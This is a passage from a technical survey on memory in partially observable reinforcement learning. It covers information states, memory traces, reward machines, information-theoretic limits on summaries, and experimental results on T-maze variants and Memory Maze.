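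The self-prediction condition is that it also predicts its own next value as well as the history does:

$$\Pr(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

A summary that meets both is an *information state*, and the best policy based on it does as well as the best policy based on the full history. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, and the summary predicts that. One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the expected value of the next summary, and the current summary predicts both. The same argument applies to every earlier step, so any two histories with the same summary give every action the same value.

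An agent also needs to update its summary using only the old summary, its action and the new observation. If it can do that, and the summary predicts the next observation as well as the history does, the self-prediction condition follows. Predicting observations is easier to check, but it can force the agent to store information it doesn't need. For example, if a television in the room is playing a film that doesn't affect the task, a summary that ignores the television can be an information state even though it doesn't help predict the film's next frame.

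The belief state meets both conditions, but some tasks have a much simpler information state. One example Subramanian and colleagues collect is a machine that wears out through a series of states and costs more to run in each. Its operator can learn its state only by stopping it for an inspection, and may then repair or replace it. An information state here consists of only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then, however long that has been. The operator can also maintain this summary without knowing how fast the machine wears out, which they would need to know to compute a belief.

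The conditions are stricter than good decisions require. In Bakker's T-maze, an agent that remembers the sign and sees its current square can act perfectly by walking east to the junction and turning to the side the sign indicated. Yet the sign and the current observation are not an information state, because the chance that the next step reaches the junction depends on how far the agent has walked. Adding a count of the squares walked makes them an information state but doesn't change the agent's actions.

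### The cost of a rough summary

A summary that a program learns from data will rarely meet the conditions exactly. Suppose the agent estimates how rewards and next summaries depend on the current summary, treats the estimates as exact, and computes the best policy for them. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest error in the expected reward at step $t$, over every possible history and action. Let $\delta_t$ be the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next summary, adding up the absolute differences in probability. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give the bound for a task that goes on forever with discount factor $\gamma$. The policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable with the full history by at most

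$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are discounted averages of the errors at each step, and $\rho$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values of any summary.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the errors are $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, then total discounted reward is at most 10, $\rho$ is at most 5, and the loss is at most $20 \times (0.01 + 0.045) = 1.1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives weight to rewards about a hundred steps ahead, the same errors give a bound of 101, which is more than the maximum total reward of 100. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for tasks with long horizons unless the summary's predictions are extremely accurate.

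For a task with a fixed number of steps, Subramanian and colleagues bound the loss by twice the sum of the errors, with each $\delta_t$ multiplied by the corresponding $\rho$. Suppose the summary in Bakker's T-maze records only the agent's position and omits the sign. The next position and every reward before the junction can then be predicted perfectly from the summary. At the junction, turning north earns 4 or −0.1 depending on the sign, so the best single prediction is 1.95 and the error is 2.05. The bound is therefore 4.1. The true loss is 2.05, because the agent earns 1.95 on average instead of the possible 4. The bound and the loss are the same for any corridor length.

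The bound covers many approximations that researchers had analysed separately. A window is generally not an information state, but Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that their window process is an approximate one. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for an agent that has no probabilities and must guard against the worst possible outcome. The paper's learning example is a toy problem with simple dynamics.

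Because the two errors are measurable, a program can also learn a summary by reducing them. A recurrent network compresses the history, a second component predicts the next reward and summary, and training penalises the squares of both errors. Sinha and Mahajan report that this penalty significantly improved two recurrent learning methods in the larger and more complicated mazes of the Minigrid benchmark. It made no measurable difference to a third method, in which the part of the program that scores actions has access to the hidden state during training. These gains do not show that the theorem's guarantee held, because the theorem requires a small error on every possible history and training only reduces the average error on the histories the agent encounters.

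With an information state, an agent loses nothing by always taking the same action when its summary is the same. This can fail when the summary leaves out something important. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of cells in which one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action follows a fixed but irregular pattern along the row, and the agent sees only which of two colours its cell has. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed rule from colours to actions has a discounted return of about 4.0. An agent with a clock can follow the pattern without looking at the cells, and gets the maximum of 10. In another of their examples, an agent that observes nothing does best by choosing at random, taking one of the actions with a probability of about 0.39.

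Q-learning converges for summaries of this kind under conditions similar to those for windows, but the policy it reaches depends on how the agent explored. In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### Memory traces

The summaries so far require either a model of the task or a trained network. Eberhard and colleagues analyse one that requires neither, a running average of everything the agent has seen:

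$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,y_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest observation written as a vector, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older observations fade from the trace. In the usual one-hot encoding, each possible observation has its own coordinate, which is 1 when the agent sees that observation and 0 otherwise. A task with five possible observations then has a trace of five numbers, however long the history is.

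The average need not lose any information. Eberhard and colleagues prove that two different finite histories always have different traces if $\lambda$ is a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) and no observation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Apart from a constant factor, each coordinate of the difference between the two traces is a polynomial in $\lambda$ whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and at least one of these polynomials has a nonzero coefficient. If a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms makes that polynomial zero, then $q$ must divide the leading coefficient, which is 1 or −1, so $p/q$ must be a whole number. Since $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, it cannot make the polynomial zero, and the traces differ.

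Without these conditions, different histories can have the same trace. If $\lambda$ is about 0.618 (the golden ratio minus one), then $\lambda + \lambda^2 = 1$, so an A after two Bs leaves the same two equal numbers as a B after two As. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and infinite histories, an A after endless Bs has the same trace as a B after endless As. If the observations are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ a 2 seen one step ago counts exactly as much as a 1 seen now.

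A trace that determines the whole history is technically an information state. The difficulty is in reading it. If two histories agree on their last $m$ observations, their traces are at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda^m$ apart, so differences in the distant past leave only a faint mark. For an early cue that the agent sees once, the weight in the trace is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^k$ after $k$ further steps:

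| | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 70/71$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent sees the cue | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0141 |
| 8 steps later | 0.0020 | 0.0430 | 0.0126 |
| 70 steps later | $4 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.00006 | 0.0052 |

After eight steps, 0.4% of the cue's original weight remains with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 43% with $\lambda = 0.9$. A slower trace gives the cue less initial weight but keeps a larger fraction of it. For a cue that the agent needs $k$ steps later, the best compromise is $\lambda = k/(k+1)$, which gives the third column.

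These weights determine how steep a function the agent must learn. Suppose an action is worth 1 after one cue and −1 after the other, and the cue is 70 steps old. With $\lambda = 70/71$, the two traces are 0.0074 apart, so the value must change at a rate of about 270 per unit of distance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rate is about $3 \times 10^{21}$. A function's largest rate of change is its *Lipschitz constant*, and neural networks learn functions with small constants more easily.

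### When traces beat windows

If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the newest observation has more weight than all the older ones together. Histories with different recent windows therefore have traces in separate clusters, and a function of the trace can match any function of a window. Eberhard and colleagues compare windows and traces by counting how many functions it takes to approximate every candidate function to a given precision. The logarithm of that number, the *metric entropy*, appears in their bound on the error after learning from a given amount of data. They prove that for every window length, there is a trace method with at least as small an error and the same metric entropy up to a constant factor. Windows can match traces in a similar way as long as $\lambda$ is below 1/2.

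When $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the clusters can overlap, and the guarantee that the trace can imitate a window disappears. But it may not matter that the traces of different histories are close together if many of those histories never occur, as in the T-maze. In the version Eberhard and colleagues use, an episode consists of the sign, a run of identical corridor squares, and a final marker that shows which turn matches which sign. This gives $k$ observations per episode, each with five possible values. The theorem is about estimating the value of always turning the same way at the end. A window needs all $k$ observations to estimate this value without error, so its metric entropy grows at least as fast as $5^k$. A trace with $\lambda = (k-1)/k$ needs a Lipschitz constant of only $\sqrt{2}\,e\,k$, where $e \approx 2.718$, and its metric entropy grows no faster than $k^4$.

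The constants in these formulas are large, so for values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.1, the upper bound for traces is smaller than the figure for windows only when $k$ is 21 or more. Above that, the gap grows quickly because each extra square multiplies the window's figure by five. The metric entropy is also only a proxy, and Eberhard and colleagues acknowledge that a large value does not prove that a method will learn slowly.

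Their first experiment tests how well an agent learns to predict reward on a random walk. The walk has 1,001 positions in a row, and each step moves the agent to a random position up to 100 places away. The agent gains 1 for going off the right end and loses 1 for going off the left. Half the time it observes which of 11 stretches of the row it is in, and otherwise it observes a random stretch. A trace needs 11 learned weights, while a window of length $m$ with a separate weight for every possible content needs $11^m$. At $m = 5$, the window needs 161,051 weights, more than the 100,000 steps of experience in each run. Over 100 runs, the trace gave significantly lower errors than this kind of window. A smaller window method with $11m$ weights did not beat the trace either, although it could give each past observation any weight.

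In the second experiment, agents learned to act in a T-maze using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with about a billion steps of training and 50 runs per setting. One agent received the last $k$ observations, while the other received the current observation and a trace with $\lambda = (k-1)/k$. The trace agent succeeded more often in long corridors, where the window made the network's input very large and learning difficult. Both designs relied on knowing the corridor's length, which set the window size and $\lambda$. In a less familiar task, an agent wouldn't know how far back its cue was.

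The T-maze also suits traces because the sign's two symbols never appear again. Each symbol has its own coordinate in the trace, and nothing the agent sees in the corridor adds to it. If the same symbols appeared later with no bearing on the goal, they would add to the same coordinates, and the more recent appearances would weigh more. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a misleading symbol one step ago has about twice the weight of a real cue eight steps ago.

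### Rewards that depend on past events

In some tasks the agent can see everything about the present, and only the reward depends on the past. Suppose an agent moves around a grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door if it has already visited the key, and 0 if it hasn't. It sees which square it is on but not whether it has visited the key, so the reward is non-Markov with respect to the square.

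Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, handle such tasks with a small automaton that runs alongside the agent. A *reward machine* has a finite set of states and changes state when certain events occur. In each state it has its own rule for giving rewards. A separate *labelling function* detects the events from what happens in the environment. For the key and door, the machine needs two working states and an end state:

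| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no key yet) | door | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ (no key yet) | key | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (key visited) | key | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (key visited) | door | end | 1 |

If no relevant event occurs, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. When an agent visits the door, then the key, then the door again, the machine stays in $u_0$, moves to $u_1$, and then moves to the end, giving rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The agent can wander for any number of steps between the key and the door, and the machine will remain in $u_1$.

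The pair (square, machine state) is Markov. It predicts the reward and the next pair, so it meets both conditions for an information state. On a grid of 100 squares there are 200 such pairs before the end, and any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can work with them. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy for the pairs earns the same expected reward in the original task. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) puts the same result in terms of memory, stating that the best strategy on the pairs needs no memory of its own and becomes a finite-memory strategy when the agent sees only the environment.

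Knowing the machine can also speed up learning. An agent that reaches the door without the key can work out from the table what it would have earned with the key and learn from both cases at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that such methods needed less experience and often produced better policies.

A reward machine can represent a reward only if a finite number of states can track everything the reward depends on. Such rewards can involve sequences, loops and conditions, such as bringing coffee to an office without stepping on a decoration, but they can't require unlimited counting. A machine can reward the fifth visit to a room, using one state per visit, but it can't reward visiting room A exactly as often as room B over an episode of any length. The method also depends on the labelling function. If it misses the visit to the key, the machine stays in $u_0$ unless the agent goes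 back to the key.

In the example, a programmer wrote the machine and so decided in advance what the agent should remember. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that programs can also learn machines from data or demonstrations. The learner must then find an automaton that explains the rewards it has seen. A one-state machine fails once the same move at the door has earned a reward of 0 in one episode and 1 in another. The learner can then infer that something earlier made the difference, but not what it was. If the agent crossed a rug on the way to the key in every successful episode, a machine that tracks the rug fits the data as well as one that tracks the key. Until the agent first opens the door, a machine that never gives a reward also fits. Finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is also NP-hard.

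### A limit on summaries written in advance

The T-maze and the key task each need one bit because the designer knows from the start which question the agent will face. When a harness condenses a long task, that question is usually unknown. The *index problem* from communication complexity models this difficulty. One person has $n$ independent random bits and sends a single message to another, who then learns a randomly chosen position $i$ and has to name the $i$-th bit. The message represents the summary, and the position represents which bit is needed later.

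Suppose the answer must be right 90% of the time. Let $M$ be the message, $s$ its length in bits, and $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ the original bits. Then

$$s \;\ge\; I(M; X_1, \ldots, X_n) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(M; X_i) \;\ge\; n\,(1 - H(0.9)) \;\approx\; 0.53\,n.$$

A message of $s$ bits can carry at most $s$ bits of information, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because the $X_i$ are independent, so information about one is not also information about another. For the third, a yes-or-no answer that is right 90% of the time leaves at most $H(0.9) \approx 0.47$ bits of uncertainty about $X_i$. Each $X_i$ starts with one bit of uncertainty, so the message must remove at least 0.53 bits on average.

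A summary of a thousand independent yes-or-no facts therefore needs at least 531 bits for 90% success and at least 919 bits for 99%. Storing some facts exactly and guessing the others takes 800 bits to reach 90%, but better codes can approach 531 when there are very many facts.

The bound applies to any summary, whether it is text, the activity of a recurrent network or a memory trace. It applies to a trace because a computer stores numbers to limited precision. Five exact numbers could encode a history of any length, but five 32-bit numbers hold only 160 bits. With 160 bits, no method can be right about a thousand independent facts more than about 73% of the time.

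The index problem also shows that an agent may have to remember far more than the mutual information between past and future, the quantity that determined the window length in Sharan and colleagues' theorem. The future consists of a random position and the bit at that position, so the past provides only one bit of information about it. Yet a summary that always gives the right bit must preserve all $n$ bits, because the position isn't known in advance. Sharan and colleagues cite a general result that a sufficient memory string sometimes has to be exponentially longer than the mutual information.

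Real histories are rarely like $n$ independent coin flips. If a thousand facts about a program follow from fifty design rules, a summary can store the rules instead. Some facts are also needed more often than others. Suppose that 90% of later questions concern a known set of 50 facts out of a thousand. Storing those 50 bits and guessing the rest gives 95% success, in less than a tenth of the space that the bound requires when every question is equally likely. Other facts, such as the contents of a file, remain available in the environment, so the summary only needs to record where they are. The limit, which also applies to rolling summaries written by a language model, is most restrictive for unpredictable details that appeared only once and seemed no more important than the others at the time.

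Keeping the raw record avoids the problem, because the agent chooses what to read after it knows the question. Pointing to one of a thousand facts takes about 10 bits, and the answer takes one more. The record still occupies $n$ bits, but they can be stored on disk, outside the model's context, as in a complete log of a game. The agent depends on its search finding the right entry, and it also has to realise that it should search. In the index problem, the second person receives the position $i$, but an agent in a real task often gets no such prompt.

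## Experiments with agents trained on memory tasks

An agent needs only one bit of memory to solve Bakker's T-maze, but it has to learn by trial and error which bit to keep. Researchers study this by using reinforcement learning to train agents on small tasks with an adjustable distance between cue and decision. The agent's network starts with random weights, and the agent learns only from its rewards over millions of steps. The designer of the task knows which observation matters, when the agent will need it, and what score an agent without memory can reach. If success falls from 100% to 50% when only the length of the corridor increases, the extra distance is the cause.

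Often something else does change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, object that enlarging an environment alters the decision problem itself, and that hiding parts of the state ignores how much each part is worth to the agent. A lower score then can't be put down to memory alone. In one of their alternatives, the agent sees a mixture of two successive states of an ordinary task, such as $o_t = s_t - w\,s_{t-1}$. To recover the present state, it has to combine all its observations:

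$$s_t = o_t + w\,o_{t-1} + w^2\,o_{t-2} + \ldots$$

The best action in each state stays the same, and $w$ alone sets how far back the agent must remember. An observation from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.001 in the sum when $w = 0.5$ and 0.74 when $w = 0.97$. In a task where the agent had to name the interval containing the state, scores fell steadily as the required memory grew. The effect was weaker and less regular in a pole-balancing task.

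Results from these experiments do not carry over directly to large pretrained models. The networks are small, with one or two million parameters in one of the 2026 studies, and each is tested on the kind of task it trained on, so it has already learned from rewards what to remember. A language model usually faces a task it has not trained on and has to infer from the text what will matter later. The experiments can show that a type of network, trained in a certain way, fails beyond a certain distance, but they do not test whether a pretrained model built from the same components fails there too.

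### Memory length and credit assignment length

An agent may fail a T-maze because it can't remember the sign until it reaches the junction, or because it can't work out which of its many earlier actions led to the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate length for each difficulty.

*Memory length* is how far back the history must reach for a given quantity to be determined as well as by the whole history. For the reward, it is the smallest $n$ such that

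$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \text{last } n \text{ observations and the actions between them},\; a_t]$$

at every step, for every history and action. The transition memory length $m_{\text{transit}}$ is defined in the same way for the probabilities of the next observation. A policy $\pi$ has a memory length $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$, the number of recent observations that its choice of action really depends on, and a value memory length $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$, the number needed to determine the expected future reward of each action.

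Ni and colleagues prove that, for an optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the shortest possible memory,

$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an agent that can compute the value of every action from its last $n$ observations can also pick the best action from them. The right-hand inequality holds because, if the last $m$ observations determine the expected reward and the probability of each next observation, windows of length $m$ can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP.

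The theorem is useful because a designer can often determine a task's reward and transition lengths from its rules, while the memory an optimal policy needs is hard to compute. But the bound can be very loose. In Repeat First, the agent must keep naming the first observation of the episode. The reward depends on that observation throughout the episode, so the bound is the length of the episode, 831 steps in one version. The optimal policy has a memory length of only 2, because an agent that answered correctly on the previous step can repeat that action.

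*Credit assignment length* is the number of steps it takes for a better action to produce a higher total reward. Let $G_n(h_t, a)$ be the expected total reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h_t$ and then follows its policy. The credit assignment length at $h_t$ is the smallest $n$ for which a best action has a higher $G_n$ than every action that is not best. A policy's credit assignment length is the largest of these values over the histories it visits, and a task's is the smallest credit assignment length among its optimal policies. If a task gives its only reward at step 100, its credit assignment length is 100.

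Ni and colleagues estimated the memory and credit assignment lengths of existing benchmarks and found that many tests of memory also test credit assignment. In five of the tasks designed to test memory, including Bakker's T-maze, both lengths are as long as the episode. Bakker's agent gets no reward for walking east rather than west in the corridor, so the benefit of walking east appears only at the junction. An agent with adequate memory may therefore fail the task because it has not learned to walk down the corridor. Other supposed memory tasks require little of either ability. In some simulated robot tasks, for example, the agent can work out the missing velocities from two successive positions.

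### The Passive and Active T-Mazes

To separate the two abilities, Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes that differ by one square. In the *Passive T-Maze*, the agent starts at the sign. An episode lasts $T$ steps, just enough to walk straight to the junction and turn. The agent loses $1/(T-1)$ at every step it is behind schedule, and the correct turn gives a reward of 1. An optimal policy therefore has a return of 1, and a policy that ignores the past averages at most 0.5. The memory length is $T$, but the credit assignment length is 1 because a wrong move in the corridor is penalized immediately.

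In the *Active T-Maze*, the sign is one step to the left of the starting square, and the agent has to read it before walking right. An agent that skips the sign and goes straight to the junction receives no penalty on the way, but it gets 0.5 on average at the last step, while an agent that read the sign gets 1. The rewards don't distinguish the two first moves until then, so the credit assignment length is $T$ as well.

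The experiment compared LSTMs with transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer keeps past observations in its input and uses *attention*, learned weights that set how much each observation contributes to the current decision. Both kinds of agent had access to the full episode and trained for up to 10 million steps, with ten runs per setting.

In the Passive T-Maze, the transformers solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, where their return was below the 0.5 available without any memory. In the Active T-Maze, both architectures failed at 250 steps. The transformers had remembered for much longer in the passive version, and their returns in the active version were above zero, so they were reaching the junction. Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck. The task is also circular, because the agent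 earns nothing from reading the sign until it has learned to use it, and it can't learn to use it without going to read it.

Transformers outperformed LSTMs in the Active T-Maze at lengths of around 100. Adding layers helped at those lengths but not at longer ones, and four layers were no better than two.

The 1,500-step result is narrow because the transformer's context held the complete episode. The agent had to learn which of 1,500 stored observations to use, but it didn't have to retain the cue through some limited memory. The cue was also a single bit in a very simple input. In a version with images, the agent sees a colour, spends a long middle phase collecting apples for reward, and must then choose the door with the matching colour. When the colour was more than 120 steps old, transformers chose correctly slightly more often than LSTMs, but both were close to the one third expected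 from guessing. The transformers earned much more total reward because they collected more apples. Transformers also needed more training than LSTMs in most of the robot tasks that require only a short memory.

These were small transformers trained in 2023. Later work has mostly examined what happens when the model can no longer see the full history. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of transformer on a T-maze with a corridor thousands of steps long. The first could attend to the full history. The second wrote a short summary after each segment of the episode and kept all its summaries. The third kept only its latest summary and rewrote it each time, much as a harness does with a rolling summary. The third needed ten times as much training as the others to reach a perfect score, and it never held that score for three consecutive checks. Gupta and colleagues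 explain that, with a single rewritten summary, the learning signal has to pass back through every rewrite to reach the sign. In the other two models, attention connects the junction directly to the full history or to the summary that first recorded the sign.

In a more realistic task, a simulated robot searched furnished homes for one object after another. The agent that accumulated summaries had a success rate 7.5% higher than the agent with the full history, while reading about an eighth as many tokens. Part of its advantage came from testing the agents for 32,000 steps after training them on 4,096. Both agents got worse beyond about 10,000 steps, but the full-history agent's performance fell further. But *Memo* is sensitive to the size of its summaries. With 256 steps per segment, 32-token summaries worked better than those of 16 or 64 tokens.

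An agent can also learn which observations to store. In the T-maze experiments of *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), agents that learned to manage a small memory soon earned as much as agents given a window of the ideal length, and more than agents whose window was too short.

Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, gave a transformer a second memory in the form of network weights that keep changing during an episode. The model learned to use information from as far back as 20 times the length of its context window. Their *X-Maze* replaces the single sign with a sequence of up to ten instructions, each with ten possible values, which the agent must repeat in order after a wait. The agent loses 1 point for each mistake, so guessing all ten gives about −9. It scored a perfect 0 when every instruction came with a label for its place in the sequence and the same label appeared when it was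 time to repeat that instruction. When the only prompt was a single signal to start, it scored about −5.7, or roughly four correct instructions out of ten. To read from this memory, the network has to produce a query resembling the entry it needs, and a label gives it something to search by. Waide and Lieck trained on recordings of perfect play, so their agent never had to discover which actions led to reward.

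### Replacing an old cue

In these mazes, a cue that was correct at the start stays correct. Many tasks also require an agent to stop using outdated information. For example, if someone moves a box in a warehouse, a robot must forget the box's old location. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls this *memory rewriting* and tests it in two environments.

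The *Endless T-Maze* joins several T-mazes end to end. Each corridor begins with a new sign that applies only to the next junction, and an episode is a success if the agent gets through all the corridors. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time with one corridor, one time in eight with three, and about one time in a thousand with ten. The corridors either all have the same length or have random lengths up to a maximum. They are at most ten steps long, so the difficulty comes more from how often the agent must replace the sign it remembers than from how far it must carry each one.

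The study trained five agents with the same basic learning algorithm, PPO. One used an LSTM and one had no memory. The third, GTrXL, is a transformer that keeps a cache of its internal activity from earlier steps. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores the past in traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores it in a matrix and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken. Their success rates in four of the sixteen settings were as follows:

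| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, of length 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10, all of length 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3, of random length up to 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10, of random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its *forget gate*. An LSTM updates its stored content $c$ by the rule

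$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its latest input and its previous output. In the corridor, the network can hold a cue by keeping $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0. When a new sign appears, it can reverse the two values and replace the old cue in a single step, however long ago it stored it.

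A fading trace has no such switch. Suppose a trace loses 10% of its content at each step. If signs are always ten steps apart, the older signs together weigh at most 54% as much as the newest, so the newest always decides the turn. If the last three signs came two steps apart, the older two have 81% and 66% of the newest sign's weight and together outweigh it. FFM has many traces that fade at different rates, so it could in principle tell the signs apart, but it would have to learn a more complicated way of reading them. This fits its results, which were nearly perfect with equal corridors and close to zero with several corridors of random length.

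A further comparison supports the importance of gates. A plain recurrent network with no gates succeeded in only a few settings. A GRU, which is simpler than an LSTM and has two gates instead of three, did much better. The LSTM performed best of the three when the test corridors were longer or shorter than the training corridors.

The evidence against attention is weaker. GTrXL failed with a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite, so its failures with ten corridors can't be attributed to rewriting. With corridors of length 5, it succeeded 4% of the time when there were five and 61% of the time when there were ten, which looks more like unstable training than a limit on memory. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL trains badly when rewards are rare. Ni and colleagues' transformers solved a much longer maze, but they received a penalty as soon as they fell behind.

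The other environment, *Color-Cubes*, requires selective updating. An agent on a small grid has to go to the cube of a given colour, but it sees the colours only at certain moments, and cubes it isn't looking for sometimes jump to new squares. It must update the remembered position of the cube that moved and keep the others, because any of them may be the next target. With three cubes and three targets, every agent scored zero. In the version with one cube and nothing to rewrite, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time and the other three agents with memory always succeeded. The LSTM is therefore not the best memory for every task, despite its advantage in the Endless T-Maze.

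### Keeping, overwriting and combining

New information can also change the meaning of old information without replacing it. For example, if a sign points left and a marker halfway down the corridor means "do the opposite", the agent can use the marker only if it remembers the sign.

In *ALER* (October 2026), Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues sort observations by how they affect the currently correct answer. If an observation leaves the answer unchanged, the agent must keep what it has stored. If it sets a new answer regardless of the old one, the agent must overwrite what it has stored. The agent must combine any other observation with the stored content, a process the paper calls *experience fusion*.

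The paper also calculates how much memory such tasks need. If the agent's memory can be in $M$ states at the junction, and $K$ answers are equally likely, the agent succeeds with probability at most $M/K$. A two-way maze with "opposite" markers needs two states, since the agent can store only the correct turn and flip it at each marker. If another marker restores the original sign, the agent needs four states, because it must remember the original sign as well as the current turn. The hardest combination in the study needs ten states. It includes one marker that cancels the next marker and one that repeats the last marker that took effect.

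ALER, the agent that the paper introduces, has a separate component for each requirement. An LSTM follows the latest observations, and ten memory slots hold content for longer. At each step, the agent computes new content $x$ from the LSTM's state and writes it to the slots with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-w_i)\,m_i + w_i\,x.$$

When one weight is close to 1, that slot's old content disappears and the other slots barely change. A slot keeps its content as long as later writes go to other slots. A learned gate combines what the agent reads from the slots with the LSTM's state before the agent chooses an action.

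ALER's success rate was 1.00 in fifteen of the sixteen settings of the Endless T-Maze and at least 0.82 in the other. After training on ten corridors of length 10, it still succeeded every time at length 30, whereas an LSTM agent's success rate fell below 50% at length 20 and to zero at length 30. With the new markers, ALER reached at least 0.99 on all five combinations, while the LSTM ranged from 0.78 to 1.00.

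These results do not require separate components, though. S5, a recurrent network with a simpler update rule and no LSTM-style forget gate, scored at least 0.80 in every Endless T-Maze setting and at least 0.99 on every marker combination. With settings tuned for the marker tasks, GTrXL scored at least 0.99 on four combinations and 0.92 on the hardest. Its success on these tasks is further reason to doubt that its Endless T-Maze scores show a general weakness of attention.

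Tests of ALER's internal state show that its slots and LSTM divide the work only partly. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the current sign from the slots. The classifiers' accuracy rose from 52%, about chance, to 99% after the first write in a new corridor, so a single write stores the sign. In the hardest marker task, however, classifiers read the original sign more accurately from the LSTM's state (98%) than from the slots (85%). Cutting off the slots in the trained agent reduced success on that task from 100% to 72%, while cutting off the LSTM's direct path to the decision instead reduced it to 21%.

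The *Rune Multi-Corridor* task has more branches at the junction (4, 8 or 16), and the sign gives the number of the correct one. With four branches, ALER and the LSTM always succeeded when there were no markers. With an inverting marker, ALER succeeded 83% of the time and the LSTM 77%. With eight or more branches, none of the eight architectures in the study succeeded more than 35% of the time, and ALER scored zero in three of the four settings.

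Eight branches require only three bits of memory, so capacity is an unlikely explanation. The rewards give a better one. A correct choice earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and every other step costs 0.01. Walking ten steps to the junction and guessing among eight branches gives, on average,

$$-0.10 + \tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{7}{8} = -0.85,$$

while an agent that never chooses loses only 0.20 before the episode ends. Choosing a branch pays only if the agent is right more than 45% of the time, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to read the sign learns to avoid choosing. Many of the success rates are indeed zero, well below what guessing would give. The same incentive exists with four branches, where five of the eight architectures scored zero without markers. The task therefore shows how the rewards can stop an agent from learning to use its memory, but it says little about how many bits the memory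 could hold.

ALER's advantage was also much smaller when it had to recognise signs and markers in images. Across ten such settings, it succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the LSTM. On the three more demanding marker combinations, neither agent exceeded 69%, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces *Memory Maze*, which tests whether an agent can remember many facts at once, as it would have to when finding its way around a building. A T-maze tests memory for very few. In *Memory Maze*, the agent moves through a randomly generated maze with a first-person view. The border of the image shows the colour of the object the agent must find next. When the agent touches that object, it gets a reward of 1 and a new target. The walls and objects stay in place for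 the whole episode, so an agent that remembers where they are can take the shortest path to each target instead of searching again.

Rewards are frequent enough to make credit assignment a smaller problem. Ni and colleagues put the credit assignment length of the largest maze at no more than 225 steps in a 4,000-step episode. An agent without memory can still find some objects by wandering, so it can start learning.

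Pasukonis and colleagues recorded ten episodes per maze size from one person who had experience with first-person games. They also computed the score of an "oracle" that knows the map from the start. The agents in the table trained for 100 million steps:

| Maze | Objects | Oracle | Human | Best agent in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 3 | 34.8 | 26.4 | 33.2 |
| 11×11 | 4 | 58.0 | 44.3 | 31.4 |
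| 13×13 | 5 | 74.5 | 55.5 | 27.5 |
| 15×15 | 6 | 87.7 | 67.7 | 17.7 |

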